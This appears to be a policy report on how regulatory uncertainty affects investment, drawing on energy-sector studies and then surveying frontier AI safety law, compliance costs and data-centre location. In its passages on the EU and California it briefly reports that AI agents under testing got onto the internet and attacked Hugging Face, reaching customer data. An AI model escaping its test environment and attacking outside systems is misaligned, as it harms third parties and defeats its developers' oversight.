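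The owner of a coal plant could install a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust. Scrubbers are expensive to install but cheap to run, and the owner can't get the installation money back. The owner could instead switch to coal with less sulphur, which costs more over time but is easy to reverse, or keep polluting and buy permits.

Florida, Minnesota and Texas lie at the edge of the area the rule covered. They argued in court that their pollution didn't significantly affect the air in other states, so the EPA should have left them out. In December 2008, the court excluded Minnesota but kept Florida and Texas in. For more than three years before that decision, it had been less certain that the rule would apply to plants in these states than to plants elsewhere.

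Dorsey (2019), in *Waiting for the Courts*, found that these plants cut their pollution by 13 per cent less on average. An earlier version, Dorsey (2017), *Waiting on the Courts*, covers 1,161 coal-burning units, 81 of them in the three states. Among units without a scrubber in 2004, those in the three states were 12 percentage points less likely to have installed one by 2009. Their operators seem to have bought lower-sulphur coal instead, although the evidence for this is statistically weaker.

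The pattern changed after the ruling. A scrubber takes one to two years to install, and in 2010 units in Florida and Texas became more likely to add one than units in the other states under the rule. Plants in Florida, Texas and Minnesota also went back to higher-sulphur coal. Minnesota no longer had to comply, and none of the nine units there that still lacked a scrubber added one.

Dorsey tested whether the gap arose because companies in the three states disliked pollution controls, a dislike that could also explain why the states sued. The gap remained among companies that ran plants both in the three states and elsewhere under the rule. Plants in the three states also had not lagged behind when an earlier sulphur programme became stricter in 2000.

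The published paper estimates that uncertainty delayed efficient investments, which raised the cost of compliance by $124 million. Dorsey's January 2017 draft gave a figure three times as large, so the amount seems to depend heavily on the method, but the delay in scrubber investment appears in each version. Waiting saved money for some owners, such as those in Minnesota, who didn't buy scrubbers for a rule that never applied to them.

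The value of waiting explains these results well, but so does the lower expected cost of a rule that might not apply. Suppose a scrubber costs 100 and saves the plant 150 if the rule applies but only 60 if it doesn't. An owner who is sure the rule will apply installs it. At even odds the average saving is 105, so an owner who had to decide today would still install it, but one who loses little by waiting for the ruling does better to wait. If the chance that the rule will apply is 40 per cent, the average saving is 96, and even an owner who had to decide today wouldn't install it. Dorsey's comparison can't show how many owners were in each position. It clearly shows that doubt about whether a rule will apply changes investment, but it is weaker evidence that the spread of possible outcomes does so by itself.

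Owners who could pass the cost on to their customers reacted less. In much of the United States, state regulators set electricity prices so that a utility earns a return on its equipment. The legal challenge affected pollution at these utilities' plants about a third as much as at plants without such price regulation. An AI developer has no regulator guaranteeing a return on its safety spending, so it is more like the owner of a plant without price regulation.

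The plants in this study postponed the equipment purchases that the rule was meant to bring about. A developer that doubts an AI safety rule will survive in court might likewise delay building secure facilities, or hire outside evaluators for a few months instead of creating a permanent team. The public would then be less protected even though no work had moved abroad.

### When certainty helps companies and harms the public

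In 2012, the EPA completed a rule limiting mercury, arsenic and other toxic pollution from coal plants. It expected compliance to cost $9.6 billion. Plants had until 2015 to comply, and many got an extension to 2016. Several states challenged the rule, and the Supreme Court agreed in 2014 to hear the case. In 2015 the court told the EPA to justify the rule better, but left it in force.

Gowrisankaran and colleagues (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2025) used plant closures to infer how likely owners thought it was that a federal rule on toxic pollution would be enforced. They compared how readily owners closed plants under the federal rule and under some states' own limits, which owners could be fairly sure would apply. If owners under the federal rule were slower to close plants than the model would otherwise predict, the researchers attributed the difference to doubts about enforcement.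 They estimated that owners considered enforcement certain in 2012, gave it only a 43 per cent chance in 2014, and were almost certain of it again in 2015.

These figures depend on how well the model accounts for other differences between the rules. For example, the federal rule seems to have been much more demanding. The model's estimated equipment cost is $883 million per generating unit under the federal rule and $312 million under the state rules.

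The researchers then simulated what would have happened if the government had settled the matter in 2012 instead of 2016. They kept the chance of enforcement at 79 per cent, the average of the owners' estimated beliefs, so only the date of the decision changed. This is close to the ideal comparison for separating the effects of uncertainty and strictness, though the results are simulated, not observed. Settling the matter early raised the companies' expected profits by $1.39 billion, or about 2 per cent. It also left 3.3 per cent more generating units open in 2016 and increased sulphur dioxide pollution by 6.6 per cent. The extra pollution would do the public between $0.65 billion and $1.78 billion of harm, or about 47 to 128 per cent of the companies' gain.

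As with the oil company deciding whether to drill, the effect of an early decision depends on how profitable the project is. In the paper's main example, a coal plant would earn $150 million if it stayed open, but a court has an even chance of upholding a rule that requires $200 million of equipment. The owner must decide before the court rules whether to close the plant. Staying open is worth 150 − ½ × 200 = $50 million on average, so the plant stays open. If the court ruled first, the owner would close the plant whenever the court upheld the rule, which is half the time.

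If the plant would earn only $50 million, staying open would lose $50 million on average (50 − ½ × 200 = −50), so the owner closes it. If the court ruled first, the plant would stay open half the time. An early ruling is worth $25 million on average to the owner in either case, but it closes some profitable plants and saves some that are barely profitable. Natural gas was very cheap in those years, which left many coal plants near closure, so an early ruling would have saved more plants than it closed. The model implies that an early ruling would have reduced pollution if few plants had been near closure.

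A developer with a risky, barely profitable AI project could be in the same position as the weaker plant. It might drop the project while a strict law was pending, but go ahead if the government ruled the law out. Companies that ask for certainty may therefore be right that it would help them, but it could also expose the public to more risk.

### Did the investment go elsewhere?

A company can't move an existing coal plant to another state, but it can choose where to build a new wind farm. Several studies find that places with unstable policies attract less new capacity, but these findings don't easily show whether developers built elsewhere or cancelled their projects. If a developer cancels a 10-megawatt wind farm in one state, the difference in capacity between that state and its neighbour changes by 10 megawatts. If the developer builds it in the neighbouring state instead, the difference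 changes by 20, so a study that measures only the difference can't distinguish one move from two cancellations.

Many American states require electricity suppliers to get a minimum share of their power from renewable sources. *The Effect of Regulatory Uncertainty on Investment* (Fabrizio, 2013) examined whether developers trusted these mandates less in states that had already reversed an earlier reform. Between 1996 and 2001, 24 states passed laws to restructure their electricity industries, and eight later repealed them. Companies invested less in renewable plants in states that had repealed their restructuring laws. An earlier presentation, *Investments Under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Fabrizio, 2011), reported that yearly investment after a mandate rose from 28 to 204 megawatts in states without a repeal, but only from 45 to 108 megawatts in states with one.

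Fabrizio found lower local investment but didn't track whether developers built elsewhere, so the finding doesn't show that investment moved. The effect also isn't purely due to uncertainty, because a developer who expects a state to repeal its mandate expects to earn less there.

The presentation also separates demand created by a state's own mandate from demand elsewhere in the region. In states with a history of repeal, developers responded much less to the state's own mandate but showed no sign of responding less to regional demand. They seem to have worried more about the government whose mandate created their market than about the government of the state where they built their turbines. If AI developers think the same way, unsettled EU rules would discourage them from developing models for Europe but give them little reason to avoid training models in Europe for sale elsewhere.

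Some European governments retroactively cut subsidies for projects companies had already built. Sendstad, Hagspiel and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of subsidy retraction on European renewable energy investments*, compared EU countries from 2000 to 2017. They found that a retroactive cut reduced the rate of investment by about 45 per cent for solar power and 16 per cent for onshore wind. This too is evidence of lower local investment. Investors had reason to expect subsidies in these countries to be smaller as well as less reliable, and some of the money may have gone to the countries used for comparison.

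*Investment under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Ishii and Yan, 2004) provides better evidence of delay. In the late 1990s, many American states were considering laws that would let independent companies compete with the local utilities. The paper compares investment in new power plants across 48 states from 1996 to 2000. Companies invested less while a law was on its way, and the further off it was, the less they invested. Once a law had passed, investment was slightly above normal. In California, developers filed no applications for new plants in 1995 or 1996. The state passed its law in September 1996, and applications rose from 1997 onwards.

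Independent companies also built a good deal in Florida and Mississippi, which hadn't passed such a law and were among the least likely to. Ishii and Yan explain that a company has nothing to wait for if it is sure the rules won't change. Some of these plants might otherwise have gone to states where a law was pending, which would be diversion, but the study didn't test this. A plant in Mississippi is also a poor substitute for one in California, because it can't easily serve the same customers. An AI developer has more freedom to choose its location, since it can serve customers in one state from a data centre in another.

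Florida also posed legal risks. Duke Energy began work on a plant at New Smyrna Beach in 1998 with the support of local regulators. Three utilities challenged the project, and in 2000 the state's supreme court revoked a certificate it needed.

Ishii and Yan point out a weakness in their comparison between states. If a new law would make power plants more profitable, a company might wait for it even if it were certain to pass. Investment would then fall before the law and recover afterwards, even though there was no uncertainty.

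*Assessing and managing regulatory risk in renewable energy* (Holburn, 2012) compares Texas and the Canadian province of Ontario in detail. Both set large renewable energy targets early, but Texas greatly exceeded its targets and Ontario missed its own.

| | Texas | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| How it set its targets | Laws of 1999 and 2005 | Government announcement in 2003 |
| Target | 5,880 MW by 2015 | 2,700 MW by 2010 |
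| Capacity in 2010 | More than 10,000 MW | About 1,300 MW |
| Price paid for wind power, per kilowatt-hour | About 3 cents | About 8 to 11 cents |

Texas set its targets in state law. Legislators introduced more than 25 bills to change or repeal them between 1999 and 2011, and none passed. In Ontario, the energy minister could change policy by sending an order to the province's power agency, and ministers did so 46 times between 2005 and 2010. The province had a new energy minister about once a year. It began a scheme of guaranteed prices in 2006, suspended it in 2008, created a more generous one in 2009, cut the rate for some solar projects in 2010 and dropped offshore wind from the scheme in early 2011.

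Ontario attracted less investment than Texas even though it paid developers more, apparently even after allowing for American tax credits. Low prices are therefore a less likely explanation for the difference. But developers in Texas built far more than the state required, so stable targets can't be the whole explanation either. Construction costs may also have differed. Holburn calls policy risk one contributing factor and accepts that two cases can't settle the matter.

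Holburn also reports a 2008 survey of 29 wind companies. They ranked stable policy second among 15 influences on where they invest, behind wind conditions, while subsidies and tax incentives came thirteenth. When they rated Ontario on the same 15 points, policy stability came fourteenth. One chief executive said his board considered Mexico more stable than Ontario.

Of these studies, the survey comes closest to direct evidence that unstable policy diverts investment, because it asked companies how they choose between places. But companies have an interest in telling governments that they want stable support, and the survey doesn't identify any project that a company moved from Ontario to Texas.

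### Companies that invested anyway

German power companies sometimes invested even while the future rules of the EU's carbon market were unsettled. *Regulatory Uncertainty* (Hoffmann, Trautmann and Hamprecht, 2009) studied companies that made up 80 per cent of the country's power generation industry. It found that they invested to secure resources that would help them compete, to make use of complementary resources, or to relieve pressure from outside institutions.

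The wish to secure resources is probably the motive most relevant to AI. A developer might take a scarce grid connection for a data centre before the rules are settled because a competitor could otherwise get it. However, every company in the industry Hoffmann and colleagues describe faced the same unsettled rules. Their cases show that uncertainty doesn't always stop investment, but the companies might have invested more if the rules had been clear.

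In a 2022 draft paper, Wang found that American firms installed more pollution-control equipment when climate policy became more uncertain, the opposite of what the theory of waiting predicts. But at such times polluting firms were also more likely to face EPA penalties and had higher compliance costs, so they may have been responding to stricter enforcement. In Dorsey's case, the lawsuit made regulation less likely, and plants bought less equipment. In both cases, spending on pollution control rose and fell with the expected cost of polluting, which suggests that this cost matters a good deal in studies nominally about uncertainty.

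American wind developers have often built sooner because they were unsure whether a tax credit would last. Since 1992, the federal government has offered a credit for each unit of electricity that a wind farm produces in its first ten years. Congress repeatedly let the credit expire and then renewed it for a short period. Chen (2023), in *The Dynamic Efficiency of Policy Uncertainty*, found that developers completed unusually many wind farms just before the expiry dates, and concluded that the uncertainty sped up investment.

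Chen found that the rush to build left wind farms badly timed for both the demand for power and turbine technology, which was improving every year. *Green capacity investment under subsidy withdrawal risk* (2021), a theoretical paper, concludes that a company hurrying to invest before it loses a subsidy will also build less. If an AI law exempted data centres already under construction, a rush to start building might likewise produce smaller or less suitable sites.

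Investment in wind farms fell sharply whenever their tax credit lapsed. Barradale (2010), in *Impact of public policy uncertainty on renewable energy investment*, argues that these drops don't prove the common conclusion that wind farms couldn't make money without the credit. Suppose a wind farm is worth 5 without the credit and 30 with it, and there is an even chance that Congress will renew the credit next year. Waiting is worth 17.5 on average, less a year's interest, so the developer waits even though building now would be profitable. Similarly, a pause in AI investment before a vote wouldn't prove that the industry can't afford the proposed rule.

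### American wind power since 2025

President Trump suspended new federal approvals for wind projects on his first day back in office in January 2025. That August, his administration halted Revolution Wind, a wind farm off Rhode Island that was about 80 per cent complete. A judge let work resume a month later. In December, the administration suspended five offshore projects already under construction, and their developers again went to court.

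The law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that investment in American renewable energy fell by more than 36 per cent in the first half of 2025, compared with the previous six months. It warns that companies in other industries can't plan if a federal approval may not last until a project is finished. But the fall came before the administration halted Revolution Wind, and uncertainty can't explain all of it. The administration was openly hostile to wind power, so developers had reason to expect worse treatment on average. Some had probably also rushed to start projects in late 2024, before Trump took office, which would make the next six months look weaker.

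A July 2025 law then set an end date for the tax credits. To qualify, wind and solar farms had to start construction by 4 July 2026 or begin operating by the end of 2027. The law removed much of the doubt about whether the credits would continue, but it also made new projects less profitable after the deadline. If investment stays low, the loss of the credits will be a more likely reason than uncertainty about them.

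Some developers may have moved money abroad. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, reported that renewable investment in the EU rose in the first half of 2025 and suggested that developers were shifting money there from the United States. But large offshore projects take years to plan, so many of the European ones must have been under way before American policy changed. Developers could divert only money they hadn't yet committed. The owners of Revolution Wind couldn't move their nearly finished wind farm, so they sued to complete it.

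## How unsettled are the safety rules for frontier AI?

Governments that regulate frontier AI mostly require developers to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report serious incidents. At the end of 2026, the greatest uncertainty was in the United States, where developers didn't know which government would enforce these duties or when officials might block a model. The table sorts the main open questions in the EU and the United States by the five kinds of uncertainty.

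| What a developer may not know | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a rule will pass | Little: the main duties already apply | Whether Congress will pass any of several rival bills |
| What it requires | Which incidents to report, and how far the duties cover unreleased models | What Illinois auditors must check, and which state laws a federal law would override |
| Whether courts will uphold it | Little case law so far | Whether federal challenges to state laws will succeed |
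| How officials will enforce it | How the Commission will use its new powers | When officials will use older laws against developers |
| How long it will last | Whether later deadlines will slip, as others have | Whether Congress will suspend or replace state laws |

### The EU has rules but little enforcement history

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law, poses systemic risk and so falls under heavier duties. The European Commission couldn't enforce these duties for the first year. According to its guidance, its AI Office received information from developers that year and discussed compliance with them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. The maximum fine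 is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

A developer can show that it complies with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Most of the relevant companies signed it. Meta refused, objecting to "legal uncertainties" and to measures that it said went beyond the Act. Clearer drafting could have resolved only the first objection. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way, and has less idea of what the Commission will accept.

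The EU's best-known delay concerns the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than its rules for frontier AI. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, but it took effect only on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Companies therefore spent eight months unsure whether to prepare for the original date. Most high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

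The delay didn't directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out. A frontier developer might still conclude from it that the EU moves deadlines under pressure. Medical device makers drew that conclusion when the EU repeatedly extended their old certificates, which benefited those that had waited to replace them.

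The duty to report serious incidents is open to interpretation. The Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A lawyer could argue either way about whether this breach was a serious incident under the Act.

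The models were also experimental, so the Act's exclusion for research might cover them. But according to its preamble, developers should manage systemic risks throughout a model's life. The code of practice sets deadlines for a first report, from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, but these don't help a developer decide whether an incident must be reported.

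Enforcement will depend partly on staff. The AI Office has 145 employees, including 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team, a European Commission official told Tech Policy Press. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. It has also adopted rules on how it will evaluate models, choose outside experts and handle fines. Developers can look up these procedures, but they can't yet tell which shortcomings the Commission will punish.

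### Three American states with similar laws

California's SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047, the bill the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties of up to 10 per cent of a model's compute cost for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. SB 53 requires no audits, generally allows 15 days to report an incident and caps penalties at $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. For a model that cost $1 billion in compute, the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million under SB 53, compared with $100 million under SB 1047.

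California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The governor negotiated amendments to bring it closer to California's law before signing it in December 2025, according to the accounting firm KPMG. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that adds annual independent audits. Most of it takes effect in January 2027, but developers have until January 2028 to meet the framework and audit requirements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

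These three states have so far mostly copied one another, though Ball and Ramakrishnan worried that states would draw their boundaries in different places. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three have in effect created a national standard, and notes that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. A developer that prepares to comply with Illinois's rules will have done most of the work needed for the other two states.

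The audits are the least clear part. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has few established standards to follow. Bullock (2026) points out in *Congress Should Do Something* that the law gives no state agency explicit power to fill in the details. He expects developers, who choose and pay their auditors, to favour lenient ones. If he is right, the vague wording will weaken the rule in practice, and developers may not mind the vagueness.

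Developers can also create uncertainty through their own promises. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it has published, so its duties depend partly on how it worded that framework. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's framework appeared to require. OpenAI told Nolan (2026) that it was confident it had complied. Companies can reduce this uncertainty by writing more precise frameworks, although precise promises are easier to break.

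It is also unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The law requires a report when a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured as a result, and nobody reported any injuries from the attack. OpenAI might still have had to report it if the agents had deceived the company in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. A developer could therefore reasonably reach different conclusions about the same event under California and EU rules.

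### Why the pre-emption fight unsettles laws already in force

Since 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried several times to stop states from regulating AI. In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1. In the autumn, supporters tried to add a provision overriding state AI laws to the annual defence bill. Thirty-six state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose the provision (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress left it out of the bill.

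President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so it directed federal officials to challenge these laws. In January 2026, the attorney general announced a task force to bring the challenges (Department of Justice, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). As the law firm Baker Botts explains, the Commerce Department must refer a state law to the task force, the Justice Department must sue, and a judge must agree to block the law. The law remains binding until then.

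Colorado's appears to be the first state AI law the government has tried to invalidate under the order, according to the law firm Proskauer (2026). In April, the Justice Department joined xAI's suit against the law, which covers discrimination by AI systems. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's complaint didn't raise the law's effects on other states. The case is therefore a poor guide to how a challenge to SB 53 on those grounds would go. The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by 11 March but hadn't done so when the government joined the suit, so developers and states could only guess which laws it might challenge next.

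The possibility that a law will be overturned can change what companies do, even if the law survives. Suppose a developer must be ready for Illinois's audits in January 2028. Preparing early in 2027 would cost $6 million, and rushing at the end of the year would cost $9 million. If the law is certain to stay, the developer prepares early. If there is a probability p that Congress will cancel the audits before the rush begins, waiting costs $9 million × (1 − p) on average, which is less than $6 million when p is more than one in three. Coal plant owners made a similar choice when they put off buying scrubbers while the courts considered the Clean Air Interstate Rule.

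The example assumes that Congress would put nothing in the audits' place. The 2025 ban would have done roughly that, but the main federal bill would not. Six House members, three from each party, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and add duties as developers grow:

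| Developer | Size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending in three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and undergo an annual audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending | Allow a licensed outside body to assess continuously whether its precautions are adequate |

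Much of the work a developer did for Illinois would therefore still be useful. The bill would also make any loss of control reportable, which would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face. Its pre-emption clause would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on the same subjects. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets. All three had already passed, so a developer reading only the word "new" might have expected them to survive.

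The House draft from June, also by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, was much broader. Its three-year bar covered state laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock writes that this phrase appears in no existing pre-emption law, so courts have no firm precedent for it. He thought courts would probably apply it to more than the three frontier safety laws, though some commentators thought it would cover only those. If the draft had passed, Congress would have settled which level of government was in charge, but judges would have spent several years working out which state laws remained.

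Two other proposals differ on how easily the government could stop a model. The draft that senators were negotiating in September 2026 would let the government block unsafe models and would impose a duty of care on AI companies, as Stan reported. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions, and companies often learn what a court considers reasonable only through a lawsuit. Anthropic circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. Under that bill, the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court, and evaluators would need no licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to make the wording of that provision more precise.

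None of these had passed by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) last listed the FRONTIER Act as in committee, and any bill that hasn't passed lapses when a new Congress begins in January 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mixture of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard and tougher oversight have become possible. The election therefore changed both how strict developers should expect the rules to be and how sure they can be of that. A fall in AI investment after November would be hard to attribute to either change alone.

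### Old laws that officials can use without warning

Some of the most serious uncertainty comes from government actions that developers could not predict by reading the AI safety bills in Congress. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration used export control powers to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that in practice this meant withdrawing the model from the public, and that the company had no hearing beforehand.

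In November 2026, California also turned to general law, suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance provisions. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. The state seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation, the profits from the alleged violations, and court orders to end the practices. Those orders could matter more than the penalties if a judge decides how OpenAI must test its models.

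Private groups can ask for more. Four days earlier, consumer and online safety groups had sued five leading AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). A court seems unlikely to order such a broad halt, but a small chance of a very bad outcome can make a firm wait, as in the example of the training run with a one in ten chance of being blocked.

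The FRONTIER Act would remove part of this uncertainty by making the rules stricter. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a fresh finding. The developer could seek a hearing and go to court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. A developer might well prefer this to another surprise like the Fable order. But the bill would not stop states from applying general laws, so California could still bring the same suit.

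### Britain and East Asia

Britain had no binding safety law for frontier models at the start of 2026. In July 2024 the government promised legislation that would place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it then delayed the bill. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the companies. A developer in London has few safety duties today and doesn't know what a future bill would contain.

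China's binding AI rules mainly govern content. Companies whose chatbots could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering them to the public. The rules don't cover research that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. The government's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included a general AI law, but the 2025 plan did not. For Chinese developers, how officials will use their discretion when approving products is probably a bigger unknown than the text of any law.

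South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations to identify and reduce risks. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and the maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about $20,000. Japan's 2025 AI law has no fines. Companies are expected to cooperate with the government, which can investigate harm and issue guidance. Both countries could change their rules, but neither law gives a frontier developer much reason to delay a project.

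### Complaints about "regulation" often concern other rules

When companies complain about AI regulation, they often group safety rules with copyright, privacy, export control and planning rules. The other rules can be just as unsettled, but clearer safety law wouldn't settle them. xAI separated safety from copyright when it signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice but rejected the copyright chapter as overreach.

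Copyright law affects which data a developer may train on, and privacy law affects how it collects and uses personal information. Chip export controls limit where a company can send hardware. A data centre also needs local permission and an electricity supply, whatever model it runs. According to Biometric Update, the White House's proposed federal framework would stop states from regulating AI development but leave them their zoning powers over AI infrastructure. Under such a law, the owner of a planned data centre in Virginia would face no new state safety rules but could still face local objections to the site.

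A study that counted every delayed AI law would greatly exaggerate the uncertainty about the rules for training frontier models. Colorado's discrimination law and the EU's high-risk duties had some of the most confusing timetables of 2026, but both mainly concern how companies use AI in people's lives.

### What would compliance cost?

Training costs are fairly well documented. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimates that the hardware and energy for training GPT-4 cost about $40 million. It finds that these costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and projects that they would pass $1 billion for the largest runs by 2027. Data centres cost far more. OpenAI and its partners announced $500 billion of spending for about 10 gigawatts of capacity, or about $50 billion per gigawatt.

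Estimates of compliance costs are rarer and mostly cover other rules. A 2021 study for the European Commission, led by the Centre for European Policy Studies, estimated that a quality management system for high-risk AI would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,400 a year to maintain. Its estimate was for ordinary companies under an early version of the AI Act, so a frontier developer should expect to pay much more.

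The thresholds in the FRONTIER Act allow a rough upper estimate of compliance costs. A developer that only just counts as very large spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI development. Employing 100 compliance staff at $500,000 each would cost it $50 million a year, or 1.5 per cent of that spending. A developer that only just counts as large spends about $333 million a year, so 20 such staff would cost it 3 per cent. Smaller developers bear a heavier burden relative to their spending, but neither figure looks large enough to decide where a company builds a $50 billion data centre.

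Fines could cost more than staff. A company with $20 billion in turnover could face an EU fine of up to $600 million. Under the FRONTIER Act, breaking the reporting or audit rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day, or $30 million for a month-long breach. Defying an order to suspend a model could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. A developer can avoid most fines by complying if it can tell what the rules require, so unclear duties are more worrying when the fines are large.

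Delay could cost more. Suppose a new model would earn $1 billion if released today, and loses half its value with each year of delay because competitors catch up. A provisional order followed by one final order under the FRONTIER Act could keep it off the market for 135 days, which would cost the developer about $225 million. If the developer put the chance of this at 5 per cent, the expected cost would be about $11 million. That is small compared with the cost of training, but a company that had borrowed heavily against the release would worry about losing the full $225 million.

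Uncertainty over whether governments can block models is more likely to delay large investments than any other open question in safety law. That power could come from a new statute or from an unexpected use of an old one.

### Nobody publishes an index of this uncertainty

No established index measures uncertainty about AI safety rules by jurisdiction. Stanford University's AI Index counts laws that mention AI, but the count does not measure how predictable those laws are. Newspaper-based indices of policy uncertainty cover regulation in general, and one that searched for AI would also count articles about copyright suits, chip exports and arguments over data centres.

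A useful index would have to separate a rule's expected cost from the spread of its possible costs. If the index reported only the spread, a bill would score the same at a 25 per cent chance of passing as at 75 per cent, although its expected cost would be three times as high at 75 per cent.

An index of regulatory uncertainty could use forecasters' estimates of the chance that each bill will pass, survive in court and still be in force in three years. To measure unclear wording, researchers could give lawyers the same set of facts, such as the attack on Hugging Face, and record how often the lawyers disagree about whether the developer must report it. To measure uncertainty about enforcement, they could similarly ask former regulators to estimate the likely penalty. The index should give separate scores for training a model, using it internally and selling it, because a developer can do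 these in different places. It should also record when each question is likely to be settled, since a firm has more reason to wait for a vote next month than for a court ruling that may never come.

Researchers would have to collect the forecasts as events unfold. If they tried in 2028 to reconstruct what developers expected in 2026, they and everyone they interviewed would already know which bills had passed.

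## What decides where AI compute is built?

Companies build AI data centres mainly where they can get electricity and start running chips soonest, which so far has mostly meant the United States. AI safety rules hardly affect the choice. American rules on chip exports matter far more, because a company can't fill a data centre if the US government blocks chip exports to the country it's in.

### Where the chips are and who owns them

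The research group Epoch AI estimated each country's share of AI compute by adding up the performance of 417 clusters of AI chips, as of May 2025:

| Place | Share of AI compute |
|---|---|
| United States | 74.5% |
| China | 14.1% |
| European Union | 4.8% |
| Norway | 1.8% |
| Japan | 1.4% |
| Everywhere else | 3.5% |

These shares are rough estimates, because the data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and include very few of the chips that Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design for themselves. Epoch AI warns that a country's true share could easily differ by five percentage points or more, which is as large as the EU's entire estimated share.

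A newer list covers only the largest sites. In July 2026 it had more than 60 data centres, either running or under construction, which accounted for about 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute. Three were in China (Liang, 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Because the list leaves out smaller sites, it can't be used to work out China's share of the world's AI compute.

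Ownership of AI compute is even more concentrated in the United States than its location might suggest. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. This figure is based on who owns the compute, so a Microsoft data centre in Norway counts as American here, although it counts as Norwegian in the first table.

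Yet another company may use the chips, since developers such as OpenAI rent much of their compute. Epoch AI also thinks that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers. National totals of AI compute are therefore a poor guide to where frontier development happens. A country could gain many data centres that run chatbots for local customers without hosting any frontier training runs.

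### Getting power quickly

In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) tried to rank the influences on location by modelling what a 100-megawatt (MW) AI data centre would be worth over its life in ten countries. They used public data, investment research and industry interviews. In their model, the data centre would be worth about $10 billion in the United States. The table shows how much of that value various changes would remove.

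| Change at an American site | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| Opening a year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, partly passed on to buyers | $172 million |
| Hot climate, which makes cooling harder | $60 million |

Delay is expensive because a site of this size brings in nearly $200 million a month once it runs at full capacity. Cheap land and labour save comparatively little, because chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80 per cent of the cost of building a data centre and cost about the same everywhere.

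The United Arab Emirates (UAE) ranked first, the United States second and Germany last. The ranking closely matches how long a typical project takes from approval to first operation, which is 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany.

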